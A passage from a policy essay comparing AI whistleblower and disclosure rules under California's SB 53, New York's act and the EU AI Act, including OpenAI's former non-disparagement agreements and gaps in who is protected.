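No American disclosure law would have required anyone to tell the public this. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company makes a model available to others, and giving it to an outside evaluator for testing doesn't count. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If a company did that, it would never have to publish a report on those models, although they might be its most dangerous. The Office of Emergency Services may have received a summary of the risks but could not have made it public.

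Employees who speak up can lose a lot. In May 2024, Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later argued against developing AGI in secret, had refused to sign.

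SB 53 forbids frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

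These protections are strong for those who qualify, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is covered. The act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors, and may exclude an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming. Other employees keep California's general protection for reporting violations of the law, but a dangerous internal model may not violate any law.

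The act also protects only reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the authority to act. It would not protect an employee who went to Axios. This limit has some justification, because a journalist can't always tell which details would help a rival or a criminal. But it works only if officials act on the reports they receive, and the US government has not been eager to share what it knows about frontier models.

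New York's act has no whistleblower protections. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff. It can also protect someone who goes public if officials have failed to act on a report or if there is an imminent danger to the public.

From January 2027, California's attorney general must report each year on what employees have disclosed, without identifying them. A low number of disclosures would be hard to interpret, because the companies could be behaving well or their employees could still be afraid to speak.
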